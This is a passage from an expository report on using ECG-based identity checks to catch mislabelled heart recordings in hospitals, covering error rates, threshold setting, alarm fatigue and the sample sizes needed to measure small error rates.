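| *Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches* | Notes in the wrong record, before the pop-up window | 500 |
| *Minimizing electronic health record patient-note mismatches* | Notes in the wrong record, after the pop-up window | 300 |
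| Vargas Quiros and colleagues | Retinal images under the wrong person or eye, Rotterdam | 588 |
| Vargas Quiros and colleagues | The same, in a US study of eye disease | 164 |

The 2% rate assumed for ECGs equals 2,000 per 100,000, more than three times the highest rate in the table. Rates are higher in the studies that did not rely on someone reporting the error, although the studies also counted different mistakes.

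Real rates also vary between hospitals and over time. *Reduction in Hospital-Wide Clinical Laboratory Specimen Identification Errors following Process Interventions* describes a hospital where reported errors fell from 1,023 in about 2 million specimens in 2005 to 58 in about 3.8 million in 2014. In 2005, the hospital's emergency department supplied 20% of the specimens and 41% of the errors. ECG mix-ups may also be more common in emergency departments, because staff move the machines quickly from one patient to the next.

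### Why reports undercount, and how much harm they record

The largest collection of reported cases comes from ECRI, a US patient-safety organisation, which analysed 7,613 wrong-patient events that 181 healthcare organisations submitted voluntarily between January 2013 and August 2015 (ECRI, 2016). ECRI considers these a fraction of the true number, and a rate cannot be calculated without knowing how often those organisations identified patients correctly. *Adapting Verification Processes to Prevent Wrong Radiology Events* (Field) gives figures that allow a rough estimate for imaging. Pennsylvania hospitals reported 993 events in a year, against more than 16 million imaging studies, or about 6 per 100,000. The reported rate for wrong-patient scans alone would be lower, because the 993 events also include scans of the wrong body part or the wrong side.

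Staff can report only the misidentifications they notice, and they may classify those as another kind of incident. *Positive patient identification* (2024), a report by HSSIB, the body that investigates safety in English healthcare, gives the example of misidentifications recorded as medication errors. A search of the national database of serious incidents found only 171 misidentifications in almost six years. In two of the organisations investigators visited, nobody knew the extent of the problem.

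Most reported events do no serious harm. HealthExec's *Patient ID errors happen—and they can be deadly* reports that in the 1,752 ECRI events with a harm score, two patients died and 149 needed some intervention, together about 9%. The other 77% of events had no score. The 9% could be too high, because people are more likely to report an error that hurt somebody, or too low, because an error that nobody notices cannot be stopped in time. HSSIB cites one laboratory study in which one misidentification in 18 led to an adverse event, and another that put the share causing harm at up to 20%.

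One error can also harm two people, because a patient who misses a treatment may suffer as much as the one who wrongly receives it (ICU Management & Practice, 2016). With heart recordings, the patient who is missed may have no one monitoring their heart. Cardiovascular Business' *ECRI alert focuses on monitoring cardiac patients* describes reports of staff monitoring the wrong patients while others died unmonitored.

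### Checking a new ECG before filing it

In a US patent application, *Similarity scores for electrocardiography*, Elion (2006) proposed checking that each new ECG is labeled with the right patient by comparing it with the named patient's earlier ones before cardiologists interpret it. This was meant to catch errors such as a nurse recording a new patient while the previous patient's details are still on the machine.

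In this use, a false acceptance leaves an existing mistake in place. The patient is no worse off than in a hospital without the check, unless staff have become less careful because they trust it. The mistake can be serious. Medical Brief reports a lawsuit alleging that a woman had a pacemaker operation because of somebody else's heart-monitor data. According to the lawsuit, doctors discovered the error only when her record showed a cardiac event while she was not wearing the monitor.

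A false rejection makes a correct label look wrong. Usually staff only lose some time, but if they trust the result and move the ECG to another patient's file, they create the error the check was meant to prevent, and both patients' files are then wrong.

Elion preferred false rejections to false acceptances, and wanted the system to flag an ECG even when it looked fairly similar to the earlier ones. This makes sense if a person reviews every flag before anyone moves a recording. It helps to catch a mix-up early because records are hard to repair later. HSSIB describes a man with bladder cancer who arrived for an examination and learned that the hospital had cancelled it because he "had just had one". His wife believed staff had confused him with a patient of the same name, and she was still worried about his records after his death. The investigators did not examine the case themselves.

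### Confirming who used a shared watch or phone

Some watches and phones can record a single-lead ECG, which patients can send to their doctors. Families share these devices, so a recording may not be the account holder's. Mangold, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *Unlocking the potential of artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram biometrics*, trained networks at the Mayo Clinic to check that a recording belongs to the patient before it enters their record. They used 971,337 ECGs from 97,388 patients.

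At the threshold chosen on validation patients, the single-lead network had an FRR of 14% and an FAR of 11%. The twelve-lead network had an FRR of 9% and an FAR of 8%. The single lead came from ordinary hospital ECGs, so the test did not include the noisier signal of a watch. Each different-patient pair matched people of the same sex and ten-year age band, so a husband and wife, or a parent and child, may be easier to tell apart. Two brothers or two sisters of similar age may be harder, but the study did not test relatives.

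If the system wrongly accepts a relative's recording, that recording goes into the patient's file. Doctors could then treat a husband for his wife's irregular rhythm, or his normal ECG could reassure them about her.

A false rejection can lose evidence of a heart rhythm that comes and goes. People often use a watch to catch such rhythms, and although the owner can record another ECG within a minute, the rhythm may have stopped by then. The system is also more likely to fail on these recordings. The single-lead network had an AUC of 0.96 when both ECGs showed the heart's normal rhythm, and 0.90 when one showed a normal rhythm and the other atrial fibrillation or flutter. The recording a doctor most needs is therefore among the most likely to be rejected. Keeping it, marked as unconfirmed, would be safer than deleting it.

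### Finding the owner of an unlabelled recording

An unnamed ECG leaves a gap in its owner's record, but it cannot mislead a doctor about a patient. A false acceptance during a search creates a mix-up by adding the ECG to another person's history, and the true owner's record still lacks it.

Scagnetto's system gave an answer only when its confidence was high, yet 3.31% of its answers in Atlanta were wrong. That is 3,310 per 100,000, more than five times the highest error rate in the table above. In Trieste the figure was 0.14%, which is closer to what staff achieve. A hospital that automatically filed unlabelled ECGs with the Atlanta error rate would add records to its archive but could make the archive less reliable.

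Elion had a safer plan for using a search. The system would compare an unlabelled ECG from the emergency room with other recent ones, and might find a close match taken in the coronary care unit an hour later. Staff would then check that patient's paper chart, where someone might have labelled a printed copy by hand. False matches matter less in this design because staff use the search only to decide which chart to check.

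A false rejection in a search leaves the recording unlinked to any patient, so a doctor may lack an old ECG for comparison. If staff then open a new file, the patient's history is split between two records. In February 2026, BMJ Group reported on a study of 1,698 hospital patients with duplicate records and 4,388 similar patients without them. Of the patients with duplicates, 11% died in hospital, compared with 2.5% of the others.

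Duplicate records could cause harm by hiding allergies or past illnesses, but they probably do not explain a gap this large. People who visit hospitals more often have more chances to get a second record, and they tend to be sicker. The researchers could not adjust for the number of visits or diagnoses. The result is a reason to avoid splitting records, but it does not show how many deaths a missed match would cause.

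### Deciding at the bedside whether to act

Before treating a patient based on an ECG, a doctor might ask the system whether the recording is really that patient's. A false acceptance can then remove a doubt that would have stopped the procedure. In the 2014 case, a doctor who wondered about the reprint might have gone ahead if the system had wrongly confirmed that it was the patient's.

A false rejection could lead the doctor to set aside a genuine ECG that shows a heart attack, delaying urgent treatment. But staff can take another ECG because the patient is still there. If the new recording matches the disputed one, the disputed one almost certainly came from this patient, even if neither resembles the older ECG on file. Networks make far fewer errors when they compare two recordings from the same occasion, as the single-session tests showed.

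National guidance in the United States now recommends biometric checks at registration and before certain kinds of care. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, describe the recommendation and grade its evidence as medium, meaning that it rests on common sense, expert opinion or reports of harm. They are considering fingerprints, palm veins and faces, and list being "fairly constant over time" among the advantages of such traits. An ECG is less constant, particularly in the patients who most often need one.

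### Warning staff or blocking them

When a system rejects an ECG, it can either show a warning and let staff continue, or refuse to file or display the ECG until somebody determines whose it is. If the rejection is false, a warning takes up staff attention, and refusing the ECG can keep a correct recording from the doctor who needs it. A false acceptance does the same damage under both designs because it triggers neither response.

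Experience with another restriction suggests that a block can also create new dangers. In 2016, US guidance recommended that electronic record systems let a clinician open only one patient's record at a time, to prevent orders for the wrong person. Later studies, including a randomised trial, found that the limit did not reduce such errors. Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians worked around it by using colleagues' log-ins or giving orders verbally. The revised guidance dropped the recommendation. This evidence is about open records, not ECG checks, but a nurse who cannot file an urgent ECG under the right name might file it under a temporary one.

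A block makes more sense when nothing urgent depends on the recording. For example, a hospital could stop a search from attaching an old unlabelled ECG to a patient until a person had confirmed the match, without delaying anyone's treatment. A warning is safer for a new ECG in an emergency department, but warnings lose their value if staff see so many false ones that they stop reading them.

### Why false rejections gather among the sickest

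Illness is one of the main reasons a patient's new ECG no longer resembles the old ones. A heart attack can change the shape of the heartbeat from day to day, and a new bundle branch block also changes it.

Mangold and colleagues measured the effect of having a heart condition separately from the effect of a change between ECGs. When both of a patient's ECGs showed the same condition, the network correctly matched at least 88% of pairs. When only one showed a left bundle branch block, it matched 61% and falsely rejected the other 39%. It matched between 70% and 80% when only one showed atrial fibrillation or right bundle branch block.

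Even a rare ECG change can therefore account for a disproportionate share of the rejections. Suppose that 5% of correctly labelled ECGs show a new left bundle branch block, and that the system rejects 39% of these and 10% of the rest. Out of 1,000 ECGs, it would reject about 20 with the block and 95 without, so 17% of the rejections would come from 5% of the recordings.

Macierzanka and colleagues tested whether patients whose ECGs differed more over time had a higher risk of death. They measured the distance between the embeddings of two ECGs recorded 150 to 210 days apart, using 98,175 pairs from 9,385 patients. After adjustment for age and sex, each extra standard deviation of distance was associated with a 22% higher death rate at any given time (hazard ratio 1.22, 95% confidence interval 1.21 to 1.23). In this model, a patient two standard deviations above the average would have a death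 rate about 49% higher than a patient at the average, since 1.22 × 1.22 is 1.49.

The ratio fell to 1.13 when both ECGs came from outpatient visits, so some of the association probably reflects how ill hospital inpatients are. It was 1.15 after the researchers added predictions from a second network, trained to estimate the risk of death from an ECG, so the distance carried some information that the second network had not extracted from either recording. The interval around 1.22 may be too narrow, because each patient supplied more than ten pairs on average and pairs from one person are not independent. The study cannot show that the change in the ECG caused the deaths, but the association alone is enough to affect which patients a label check wrongly rejects. The system rejects an ECG when the distance passes a threshold, so wrongly rejected patients will tend to be those at higher risk.

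This makes a false rejection dangerous in a way that the false rejection rate does not measure. A doctor who reads "wrong patient" may dismiss the first sign of a heart attack as a labeling error. A better message would be that the ECG differs markedly from the patient's earlier ones, and that either the label is wrong or the heart has changed. Staff could then confirm the patient's identity and check the heart at the same time.

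Elion tried to reduce the problem by comparing only the first 40 milliseconds of each beat, because a heart attack often distorts only the later part. This would not work for every patient, because a left bundle branch block alters the spike from the start.

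## Where should a hospital set the threshold, and how many alarms would be real?

Nearly every ECG in a hospital carries the right name. A label check therefore tests hundreds of correctly labeled ECGs for each mislabeled one, so most of its alarms can be false even when its false acceptance and false rejection rates are both low.

### Why most alarms would be false

An alarm here means that the system has rejected the label on a new ECG. Let p be the mix-up rate, the share of ECGs that staff file under the wrong patient. The system rejects a share 1 − FAR of these mix-ups. It also wrongly rejects a share FRR of the correctly labelled ECGs, which make up the other 1 − p. Every alarm comes from one of these two groups, so

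share of alarms that are real = p(1 − FAR) ÷ [p(1 − FAR) + (1 − p) × FRR].

Suppose a hospital records 100,000 ECGs a year from patients who already have one on file, and 1 in 1,000 is a mix-up. That rate is assumed, but it is within the wide range that researchers have measured for other hospital records. Suppose the hospital uses the Boston network of Macierzanka and colleagues, which has an FAR of 6.4% and an FRR of 10.2%.

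- Of the 100 mix-ups, the system catches 94 and misses 6.
- Of the 99,900 correctly labelled ECGs, it rejects about 10,190.

Only about 1 in 110 alarms (0.9%) are real. A nurse who records ten ECGs each working day would see about one false alarm a day and one real alarm every five months. The check still catches most mix-ups, and only about 1 in 14,000 of the ECGs that pass it would be a mix-up.

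Macierzanka and colleagues report a positive predictive value of 93.3% for the same network at the same threshold. They count "same patient" as the positive result, so 93.3% of acceptances were correct. For alarms, the figure was 90.2%. The test used equal numbers of same-patient and different-patient pairs, as if half of a hospital's ECGs were mislabelled. If one ECG in 1,000 were mislabelled, about 99.99% of acceptances would be correct, but only 0.9% of alarms would be real.

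The next table gives the share of alarms that are real for this network and for the Trieste network from Scagnetto's February study, set at its equal error rate.

| Mix-up rate | Boston network (FAR 6.4%, FRR 10.2%) | Trieste network (FAR and FRR 2.53%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 0.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 1 in 200 | 4.4% | 16.2% |
| 1 in 50 | 15.8% | 44.0% |
| 1 in 2 | 90.2% | 97.5% |

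The alarm workload depends almost entirely on the FRR. Halving the Boston network's FAR would catch three more mix-ups a year, while halving its FRR would remove about 5,100 false alarms.

### What a stricter threshold buys

A hospital can move the threshold of the Trieste network without retraining it. On the same assumptions, with 100 mix-ups among 100,000 ECGs, its three published operating points give these results:

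| FAR | FRR | Mix-ups caught | False alarms | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.53% | 2.53% | 97.5 | 2,527 | 3.7% |
| 0.1% | 9.2% | 99.9 | 9,191 | 1.1% |
| 0.01% | 18.0% | 99.99 | 17,982 | 0.6% |

Going from the first row to the second catches about 2.4 more mix-ups a year and adds about 6,660 false alarms. The stricter threshold is worthwhile only if a missed mix-up is more than about 2,700 times as bad as a false alarm. For the step from the second row to the third, the ratio must exceed about 98,000.

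If staff need five minutes to settle a false alarm, the first step takes about 555 hours a year, or 230 hours for each extra mix-up caught. One laboratory study found that 1 in 18 misidentifications led to an adverse event. If the same rate held for these mix-ups, the hospital would spend more than 4,000 hours, over two years of one person's full-time work, to prevent each adverse event. Staff might prevent more harm by spending those hours checking wristbands.

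A hospital can use the same arithmetic to decide whether to run the check at all. At their EERs, the Trieste network raises 26 false alarms for each mix-up it catches, and the Boston network raises 109. Running either network is worthwhile if a missed mix-up does more harm than that number of false alarms.

### The threshold that costs least

A hospital that can put a cost on each error can calculate the best threshold directly. Let C_FA be the cost of a missed mix-up and C_FR the cost of a false alarm. The average cost per ECG at threshold t is

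cost(t) = p × C_FA × FAR(t) + (1 − p) × C_FR × FRR(t).

Raising the threshold by a tiny amount turns the acceptances that score just above t into rejections. Some of those are mix-ups, which saves p × C_FA × diff(t) per unit of threshold. The others are correct labels, which adds (1 − p) × C_FR × same(t). Here same(t) and diff(t) are the heights of the two score curves at t, as before. The cost is lowest where the saving equals the addition:

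same(t) ÷ diff(t) = p × C_FA ÷ [(1 − p) × C_FR].

The left side is the likelihood ratio that Brümmer and colleagues recommend. The system should accept a label when this ratio is at least as large as the right side. (The rule assumes that the ratio rises with the score.)

The invented system whose scores form two bell curves can illustrate the rule. With 100 mix-ups among 100,000 ECGs, the best thresholds are:

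| A missed mix-up costs as much as | Best threshold | FAR | FRR | Mix-ups caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 false alarms | 0.24 | 8.1% | 0.8% | 92 | 820 |
| 1,000 false alarms | 0.31 | 1.7% | 2.7% | 98 | 2,740 |
| 10,000 false alarms | 0.38 | 0.3% | 6.8% | 99.7 | 6,800 |

In the first row, a score at the threshold is ten times as probable if the signals come from two different patients as if they come from the same patient. Accepting the label is still the better choice, because correct labels are 999 times as common as wrong ones.

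The formula multiplies the mix-up rate, p, by the cost, C_FA, so a tenfold error in either shifts the threshold by the same amount. Measured rates for other hospital records run from 4 to 588 per 100,000, an almost 150-fold range. Until a hospital measures its own rate, it cannot know its best threshold closely, even if it estimates the costs carefully.

The best threshold can also differ between departments. At the hospital whose emergency department made a disproportionate share of the laboratory's identification errors, specimens from that department were about 2.8 times as likely to be misidentified as specimens from elsewhere. A similar pattern for ECGs would justify a stricter threshold there. But emergency patients are also more likely to have had a recent change in their heart, and a false alarm about a patient having a heart attack could do far more harm than the loss of five minutes,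 which is a reason for a more lenient threshold.

### A simulated filing check

In 2023, Seják and colleagues tested their network, ElectroCardioGuard, by simulating how a hospital files ECGs. They ran the test on three ECG collections, only one of which, CODE-15%, had supplied training data. For each collection, they filled a database with at least one ECG per patient from 10,000 patients (about 9,400 in one case). A simulated staff member then filed 1,000 more ECGs, 20 of them under randomly chosen wrong patients. The researchers had set the threshold on development data so that the system would catch 19 in 20 mix-ups.

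| Collection | Mix-ups caught | False alarms | FAR | FRR | Alarms that were real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CODE-15% | 18 of 20 | 22 of 980 | 10% | 2.2% | 45% |
| PTB-XL | 9 of 20 | 3 of 980 | 55% | 0.3% | 75% |
| IKEM (Prague) | 5 of 20 | 2 of 980 | 75% | 0.2% | 71% |

The target FAR was 5%. The system came close to this on CODE-15%, but on the other two collections it missed most of the mix-ups and raised fewer false alarms, so the threshold was too lenient for both.

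Staff in Prague would have seen seven alarms in 1,000 filings, five of them real, and might have concluded that the check worked very well. They would not have noticed the other 15 mix-ups, which would have entered the database.

Resetting the threshold for Prague would have shown how poorly the network performed there. Seják and colleagues report that when the system caught 95% of the mix-ups in that collection, only about 8% of its alarms were real, which means roughly 220 false alarms per 1,000 filings. They suggest that each hospital train the network further on its own ECGs.

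When the system caught a mix-up, it could also suggest the ECG's true owner by naming the patient with the highest score. The suggestion was right for 45% of the mix-ups caught in CODE-15%, 19% in PTB-XL and 7% in the Prague collection.

In the table, the share of alarms that are real depends on the simulated mix-up rate of 2%, which is little more than a guess. If the mix-up rate were 1 in 1,000 and the error rates stayed the same, the share for CODE-15% would fall from 45% to about 4%.

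### Taking a threshold to another hospital

In the eye study by Vargas Quiros and colleagues, the false alarm rate at a fixed threshold also varied between datasets, but less widely. They set the threshold to give 10 false alarms per 1,000 correctly labelled retinal photographs from Rotterdam. The same threshold gave 13.9 per 1,000 in UK Biobank and 3.7 in the US study.

Image quality affected the false alarm rate more than the country did. In UK Biobank, the threshold gave no false alarms among the better half of the photographs and 35 per 1,000 among the worse half. A hospital could therefore get the average rate it planned for while most of the false alarms came from the wards with the noisiest recordings.

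Existing mix-ups in the archive can also distort the threshold. In Rotterdam, Vargas Quiros and colleagues aimed for 15 false alarms per 1,000 and got 2.7. Experts had removed mislabelled images from the test photographs but not from the ones used to set the threshold, so each mislabelled image that the system correctly rejected in that second set counted as a false alarm. A hospital that tunes its threshold on an uncleaned archive will probably make it too lenient for the same reason.

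Work on blood tests suggests that adjusting a system to local data helps. Laboratories call a sample labelled with another patient's details "wrong blood in tube", and several groups have trained programs to detect it from unexpected changes in a patient's results. Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model for accurate detection*, tested such a program on sets of 800 and 460 results. Errors made up 5% of the results, and half of those errors were real. Recalibrating the program reduced false alarms while still catching at least 90% of the errors.

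A hospital can estimate both error rates before it shows staff any alarms. To estimate the FRR, it can run the check over its own archive and count the rejections. This count will be slightly too high because some of the rejected labels will be wrong. To estimate the FAR, it can swap the labels of some recordings and count how many of the mislabeled recordings pass.

### Can staff ignore false alarms safely?

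Seják and colleagues write that clinicians can "easily and inconsequentially" dismiss false alarms, and that a mix-up the system misses is no worse than it would have been without the system. They therefore advise hospitals to set the threshold to catch as many mix-ups as possible. This advice would be sound if staff remained as attentive after many alarms as they were at first.

Experience with other hospital warnings suggests that clinicians would ignore many of these alarms. *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events* (2025), a review, reports that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of warnings about drug interactions, depending on the health system, with a median of 87%. At one academic medical centre it describes, clinicians received an average of 48 alerts per admission, 92% of them clinically insignificant. The hospital withdrew the system and redesigned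 it to send 75% fewer alerts. In the worked example, 96% of the Trieste network's alarms are false even at its equal error rate.

*Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) explains that frequent false warnings can also make overriding a habit, so that clinicians dismiss true warnings too. If staff overrode 87% of ECG alarms, real and false alike, the hospital would correct only 13 of the 97 mix-ups that the Trieste network caught.

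These figures are a limited guide to ECG checks. An override is often the right decision, and *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity* (2026) warns against treating it as a sign of fatigue or unsafe care. Clinicians would be right to override nearly all the alarms in the worked example. Each nurse would also see few of them. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (2026) summarises a British study in which nurses who received more than 20 alerts per shift reported less vigilance and overrode more alerts than those who received fewer than 10. The Boston network would raise about 28 alarms a day across the whole hospital, so no single nurse would get close to 20 from it, although its alarms would add to the warnings nurses already get.

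The most relevant evidence comes from Farrell (2022), *Decision support or autonomous artificial intelligence*, in which laboratory staff supervised a program that checked 510 sets of blood results for wrong blood in tube. The program alone caught 90.6% of the errors, but when staff made the final decision, the share fell to 73.7%, so they must have overruled the program on many errors it had found. Staff also raised more false alarms, 11.4% against the program's 5.5%. About half of the results in this test seem to have been errors, so alarms were right far more often than they would be in a hospital. Staff who had learned to expect false alarms would probably dismiss even more of the real ones.

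Someone checking an ECG alarm may do better, because they can compare the two recordings side by side and the patient may still be in the bed. But many false alarms will involve patients whose hearts have changed, so the recordings will look different to a person too.

### How many false alarms would staff accept?

The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia asked its clinicians how many alerts should be real when it was developing a program to detect wrong blood in tube. The data scientist Brendan Graham says in a 2025 *Clinical Chemistry* podcast, *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood*, that they wanted about 20% to be real. He says the program reached this level in testing while missing very few errors.

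If 1 in 1,000 ECGs is mixed up, the predictive-value formula gives a maximum FRR of about 0.4% for this target of 20% real alarms, even if the system catches every mix-up. No ECG network described so far has an FRR that low except at a threshold that misses many mix-ups.

Two bell curves that match the Trieste network's published error rates give a rough estimate for a more lenient threshold. At an FRR of 0.3%, the FAR would be about 28%, so the system would catch 72 of the 100 mix-ups and raise about 290 false alarms a year. Compared with the EER threshold, it would miss 25 more mix-ups but raise about 2,240 fewer false alarms. The lenient threshold would correct more mix-ups if staff read 290 alarms carefully but ignored most of 2,527. However, the estimate extends the curves well beyond the published points, and a few patients with very large changes in their ECGs could make the real FRR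 higher.

Blood-test programs face the same trade-off. Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues (2025), in *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors*, assumed that 0.5% of samples were errors. When the better versions of their program caught 80% of the errors, 16% to 19% of alarms were real. When they caught only 50%, 33% to 42% of alarms were real. The researchers doubt that even the higher share is good enough for a hospital laboratory, because false alarms could undermine trust in the system.

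Even an almost perfect system would raise mostly false alarms when mix-ups are rare. At 5 false alarms per 1,000, the retinal system of Vargas Quiros and colleagues missed only 0.4 to 9.3 wrong assignments per 1,000, far fewer than any ECG network. But at a mix-up rate of 1 in 1,000, about five out of six of its alarms would be false.

In the retinal archives, the share of flagged images that had a wrong identity depended on how many errors the archive contained and how many photographs were unusable.

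| Archive | Images flagged at the strictest setting | Wrong identity | No visible anatomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotterdam | 414 | 215 (52%) | 178 |
| US study | 934 | 250 (27%) | 241 |
| UK Biobank | 552 | 23 (4%) | 470 |

Most of the UK Biobank flags were for failed photographs, so a simple quality filter could have removed them first. Loosening the threshold soon turned up few real errors. In the US study, the next round flagged 1,765 images, and only eight had a wrong identity.

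The timing of an alarm matters too. Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* (2026) said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared at the wrong moment, such as when they opened a patient's chart for another purpose. An ECG alarm would be most useful while the nurse is still at the bedside and can check the wristband or take another recording.

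### Mix-ups between patients on the same ward

Most published FARs for ECGs come from randomly chosen pairs of different people. Macierzanka and colleagues drew each mismatched patient at random from the others in their data, and the simulated staff member in Prague's test also picked a wrong patient at random. But real mix-ups usually happen between patients whom staff could plausibly confuse.

SHOT, the UK scheme that collects reports of transfusion errors, describes two typical cases. In *Near Miss* (2025), staff in an emergency department identified a patient by the wrong bed space number instead of by name, and a doctor took blood from the wrong person. In *Near Miss* (2024), a doctor took blood from a patient who had no wristband and whose name and date of birth resembled those of the intended patient.

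Two patients with similar dates of birth are about the same age, and patients on a cardiology ward often have the same disease. The same nurse may also record both ECGs on the same machine, with the electrodes slightly out of place in the same way. These similarities should make their recordings more alike than those of two random patients. The higher FAR for pairs of patients with left bundle branch block in the Boston study is consistent with this, although that test used its own threshold.

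Nobody seems to have measured the whole effect for ECGs. Sürmeli and colleagues swapped blood results only between patients on the same ward within 24 hours, and Vargas Quiros and colleagues swapped eye photographs only when the side, region and camera type matched. Neither group compared these swaps with random ones, though Sürmeli and colleagues list the comparison as future work.

The number of false alarms would not change, because the FRR does not depend on which patients staff confuse. The best threshold could change a lot. Suppose the Trieste network's FAR were four times as high for ward neighbours as for random pairs, at every threshold. At the EER threshold, the network would miss 10 mix-ups in 100 instead of 2.5. Moving to the stricter threshold would then catch almost 10 more, and would be worthwhile if a missed mix-up were worse than about 690 false alarms, compared with 2,700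 at the original FAR.

Seják and colleagues point out that a hospital can look up who was present on a given day, so a swap is much easier to find than it would be by searching the whole database. When the system rejects a label, it could compare the ECG with earlier recordings of, say, 100 other patients examined that day, and prioritize the alarm only if one of them matches at a strict threshold.

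With the Trieste network's error rates, the first check gives 9,191 false alarms at an FAR of 0.1%. If the second check has an FAR of 1 in 10,000, about 1% of those alarms would match one of the 100 patients by chance, leaving about 91 false alarms. The second check would also confirm about 82 of the mix-ups, so 47% of the priority alarms would be real, compared with 1.1% without the second check.

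This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the true owner has an earlier ECG and is on the list, and that the second comparison is independent of the first. Patients on the same ward may have more similar ECGs than random pairs of patients, and a patient whose heart has changed may have an ECG more like that of a neighbour with the same disease. But even if chance matches were five times as common, about 15% of the priority alarms would be real. Staff could review the other alarms later, when nothing urgent depends on them.

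### Trials in working hospitals

In 2023, the Prague hospital that funded the work of Seják and colleagues was preparing to use the network in its daily operations. No results from that use seem to have appeared since, and no hospital seems to have published a live trial of an ECG label check.

The closest trial used blood counts. In *A Machine Learning Model for the Routine Detection*, Farrell, Makuni and colleagues (2023) ran a program for 22 weeks in a public hospital laboratory on 38,187 results that had already passed the usual checks. Each week they tested the blood group and other red-cell markers of the five samples the program rated most likely to be errors, rather than choosing a threshold in advance. Twelve of the 110 samples came from the wrong patient, so 10.9% of the alarms were real.

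A weekly quota sets the workload without any estimate of the mix-up rate or the costs. In the worked example, five ECGs a week would mean 260 alarms a year. However, the hospital would not learn how many errors remain among the results it doesn't check. Farrell and colleagues found 12 errors, about 1 in 3,200 results, but did not test the other 38,077 samples. An ECG quota would also mostly select the patients whose hearts had changed most, and a hospital has no equivalent of a blood-group test to show whether an old recording came from the right patient.

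The team in Philadelphia also tested its program on results from before and after the hospital introduced barcode scanning of tubes and patients at the bedside. Other studies had shown that such scanning reduces wrong blood in tube. Before the change, the program flagged errors at roughly the rate that earlier research had reported, and afterwards the rate fell significantly, though not to zero. A hospital that introduces barcode scanning for ECGs could test a label check in the same way on its existing archive, without showing staff any alarms.

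## How many patients must be tested before a small error rate can be believed?

A published error rate comes from one set of patients. Testing the same trained network at the same threshold on other patients of the same kind would give a different figure. Retraining the network would also change the figure, but here the network stays fixed.

In Seják and colleagues' filing simulation, the system missed 2 of 20 mix-ups in the CODE-15% collection, an FAR of 10%. The target was 5%, but a system with a true FAR of exactly 5% would miss two or more in about a quarter of such tests.

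A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated so that, over many repeated tests, it contains the true rate at least 95% of the time. It excludes true rates that would make the observed result too unlikely. If the true FAR were 31.7%, the system would miss two or fewer of 20 mix-ups only 2.5% of the time. If it were 1.2%, the system would miss two or more only 2.5% of the time. The interval therefore runs from about 1% to 32%.

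The system missed 11 of 20 mix-ups in PTB-XL and 15 of 20 in the Prague collection, which gives intervals of 32% to 77% and 51% to 91%. Twenty mix-ups were enough to show that the threshold was too lenient for those two collections, but not to show whether the system met its target on CODE-15%. The FRR on CODE-15% is much more certain because the simulation included 980 correct labels. The system raised 22 false alarms, which gives an FRR of 2.2% with an interval of about 1.4% to 3.4%.

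The ISO/IEC rule of 30 is a rule of thumb for planning a test. If a system makes at least 30 errors in independent trials, a tester can be 90% confident that the true error rate is within 30% of the measured one. At an FAR of 10%, observing 30 errors requires 300 mix-ups. Testers can create these by swapping labels in an archive, but a live trial with one mix-up per 1,000 ECGs would need about 300,000 ECGs and some other way of finding the mix-ups the system missed.

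### When a test finds no errors

Some tests record no errors. *CrossStateECG*, for example, reported an FAR of 0.00% for people at rest. The true rate is unlikely to be zero, and the rule of three can be used to estimate how high it could be.

If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

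(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 in the rule of three comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.00. After 300 trials with no errors, the true rate could still be 1%. NIST (2015) lists a 1983 medical article by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?", among the publications on the rule.

To support a claim that the FAR is at most 1 in 10,000, a test needs about 30,000 independent trials, all without error. A system whose true FAR is exactly 1 in 10,000 would make three errors on average and would have only a 5% chance of making none. A system with a true FAR of about 1 in 43,000 would have an even chance of making none. Measuring an FAR of 1 in 10,000 to within 30%, rather than just setting a limit on it, takes about 300,000 trials.

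The FRR of an ECG network is usually much larger than its FAR, so measuring it takes fewer trials. At an FRR of 9.2%, about 330 patients with two ECGs each would produce 30 false rejections. But a hospital would need an FRR of 0.4% for a fifth of its alarms to be real, and researchers would have to test about 7,500 such patients to measure a rate that low.

### Why the number of comparisons misleads

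Both rules assume that the trials are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances for another. Two different-patient comparisons are independent only if no patient appears in both, so n patients supply only n/2 independent comparisons, and 30,000 independent comparisons would require 60,000 patients.

Researchers usually compare every patient with every other, which gives n(n − 1)/2 pairs for n patients. The next table shows the upper 95% confidence limit on the FAR, calculated by the rule of three, for tests that find no false match.

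| Patients | Pairs | Limit if all pairs were independent | Limit from n/2 separate pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 (MIT-BIH) | 1,081 | 1 in 360 | 1 in 8 |
| 90 (ECG-ID) | 4,005 | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 15 |
| 290 (PTB) | 41,905 | 1 in 14,000 | 1 in 48 |
| 20,716 (Trieste test) | 214,565,970 | 1 in 72 million | 1 in 3,500 |

The first limit is too optimistic because each of the 90 people in ECG-ID appears in 89 pairs. A few people with common-looking ECGs can cause most of the false matches, so a test that happens to leave them out may have none. The second limit is too pessimistic because it ignores almost all the data. ISO/IEC see little benefit in discarding the extra pairs, since a full cross-comparison still gives a more certain result.

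Biometrics researchers have names for the people who cause a disproportionate share of errors. "Goats" often fail to match their own stored recordings, "lambs" have stored recordings that many strangers match, and "wolves" often match other people's stored recordings. Among ECG patients, the goats probably include people whose hearts have changed since their last recording.

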